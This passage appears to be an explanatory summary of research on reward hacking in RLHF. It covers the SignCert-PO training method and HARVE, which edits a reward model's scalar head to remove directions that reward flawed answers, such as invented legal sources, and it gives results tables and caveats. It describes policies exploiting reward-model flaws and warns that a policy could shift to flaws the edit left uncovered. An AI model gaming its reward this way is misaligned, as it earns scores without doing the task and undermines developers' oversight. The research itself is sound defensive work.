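Ordinary training made both policies worse on general instructions, while SignCert-PO improved them. On summarisation, SignCert-PO helped most with the smallest reward model and made little difference for either Qwen model. A competing method that changes how the reward model is trained did better with Qwen2.5 1.5B, at 78.3%. SignCert-PO also helped most when the reward model had learned from few comparisons. It still needed a KL penalty, and training collapsed when that penalty was very weak.

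The method adds negligible computation because the reward model already produces the vectors. A training step for Pythia 1B took 7.5 seconds with or without it, so the method keeps the whole saving from a small reward model. The researchers used the gold model to choose the settings for every method they compared, and a developer without such a model might choose worse settings. The researchers also didn't test a reward model below 1B parameters or one smaller than its policy.

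### Editing the scalar head

Hacking-Aware Reward-Head Vector Editing (HARVE) removes specific weaknesses without retraining the reward model. For each kind of flaw in the legal and policy questions, Liu, Bo and colleagues take about 20 training pairs from RewardHackBench and keep those in which the reward model wrongly scores the flawed response higher. They then average the differences between the two responses' final vectors across these pairs, which gives a direction $v$ associated with a higher reward score.

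For a single direction of length 1, the new head is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha\,(w \cdot v)\,v.$$

Suppose the head's weights are $(3, 4)$ and the direction is $(1, 0)$. If a flawed response's vector differs from the good one's by $(1, -0.5)$, the flawed response scores 1 point higher. With $\alpha = 1$, the new head is $(0, 4)$, which gives the direction no weight, and the flawed response scores 2 points lower. An $\alpha$ above 1 gives the direction a negative weight. To handle several kinds of flaw at once, HARVE removes the part of the head that lies in the space spanned by all their directions.

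Liu, Bo and colleagues tested eight reward models from 0.6B to 20B parameters and chose the three or four legal and policy categories where each model was weakest. The table shows how often three of the models preferred the good response. Its last two columns give accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, averaged over five areas.

| Reward model | Chosen flaws, before | Chosen flaws, after | RM-Bench, before | RM-Bench, after |
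|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 53.2% | 85.5% | 56.9% | 62.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.2 3B | 75.1% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 70.9% |
| InternLM2-reward, 20B | 73.2% | 88.4% | 62.7% | 63.8% |

On the chosen flaws, the 0.6B model improved by 32 points, the second-largest gain among the eight models. Fine-tuning it on a mixture of the same pairs and general comparisons reached only 58.4%. The edit also raised the model's accuracy on the hard chat comparisons from 26.4% to 49.9%, but lowered its accuracy on code from 44.2% to 37.1%. On flaws that HARVE didn't target, five of the eight models improved and three got slightly worse, although the paper's text says all eight improved. The RM-Bench gains may be somewhat overstated, since the researchers considered those results when choosing $\alpha$.

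The edited model takes the same compute to score a response as before, and finding the directions takes only a few hundred forward passes. But Liu, Bo and colleagues didn't use the edited reward models in RLHF. A policy that can no longer earn reward by inventing legal sources could learn to exploit another flaw that the edit didn't cover. A developer would need to keep checking the policy's responses during training and might have to collect new pairs and repeat the edit.
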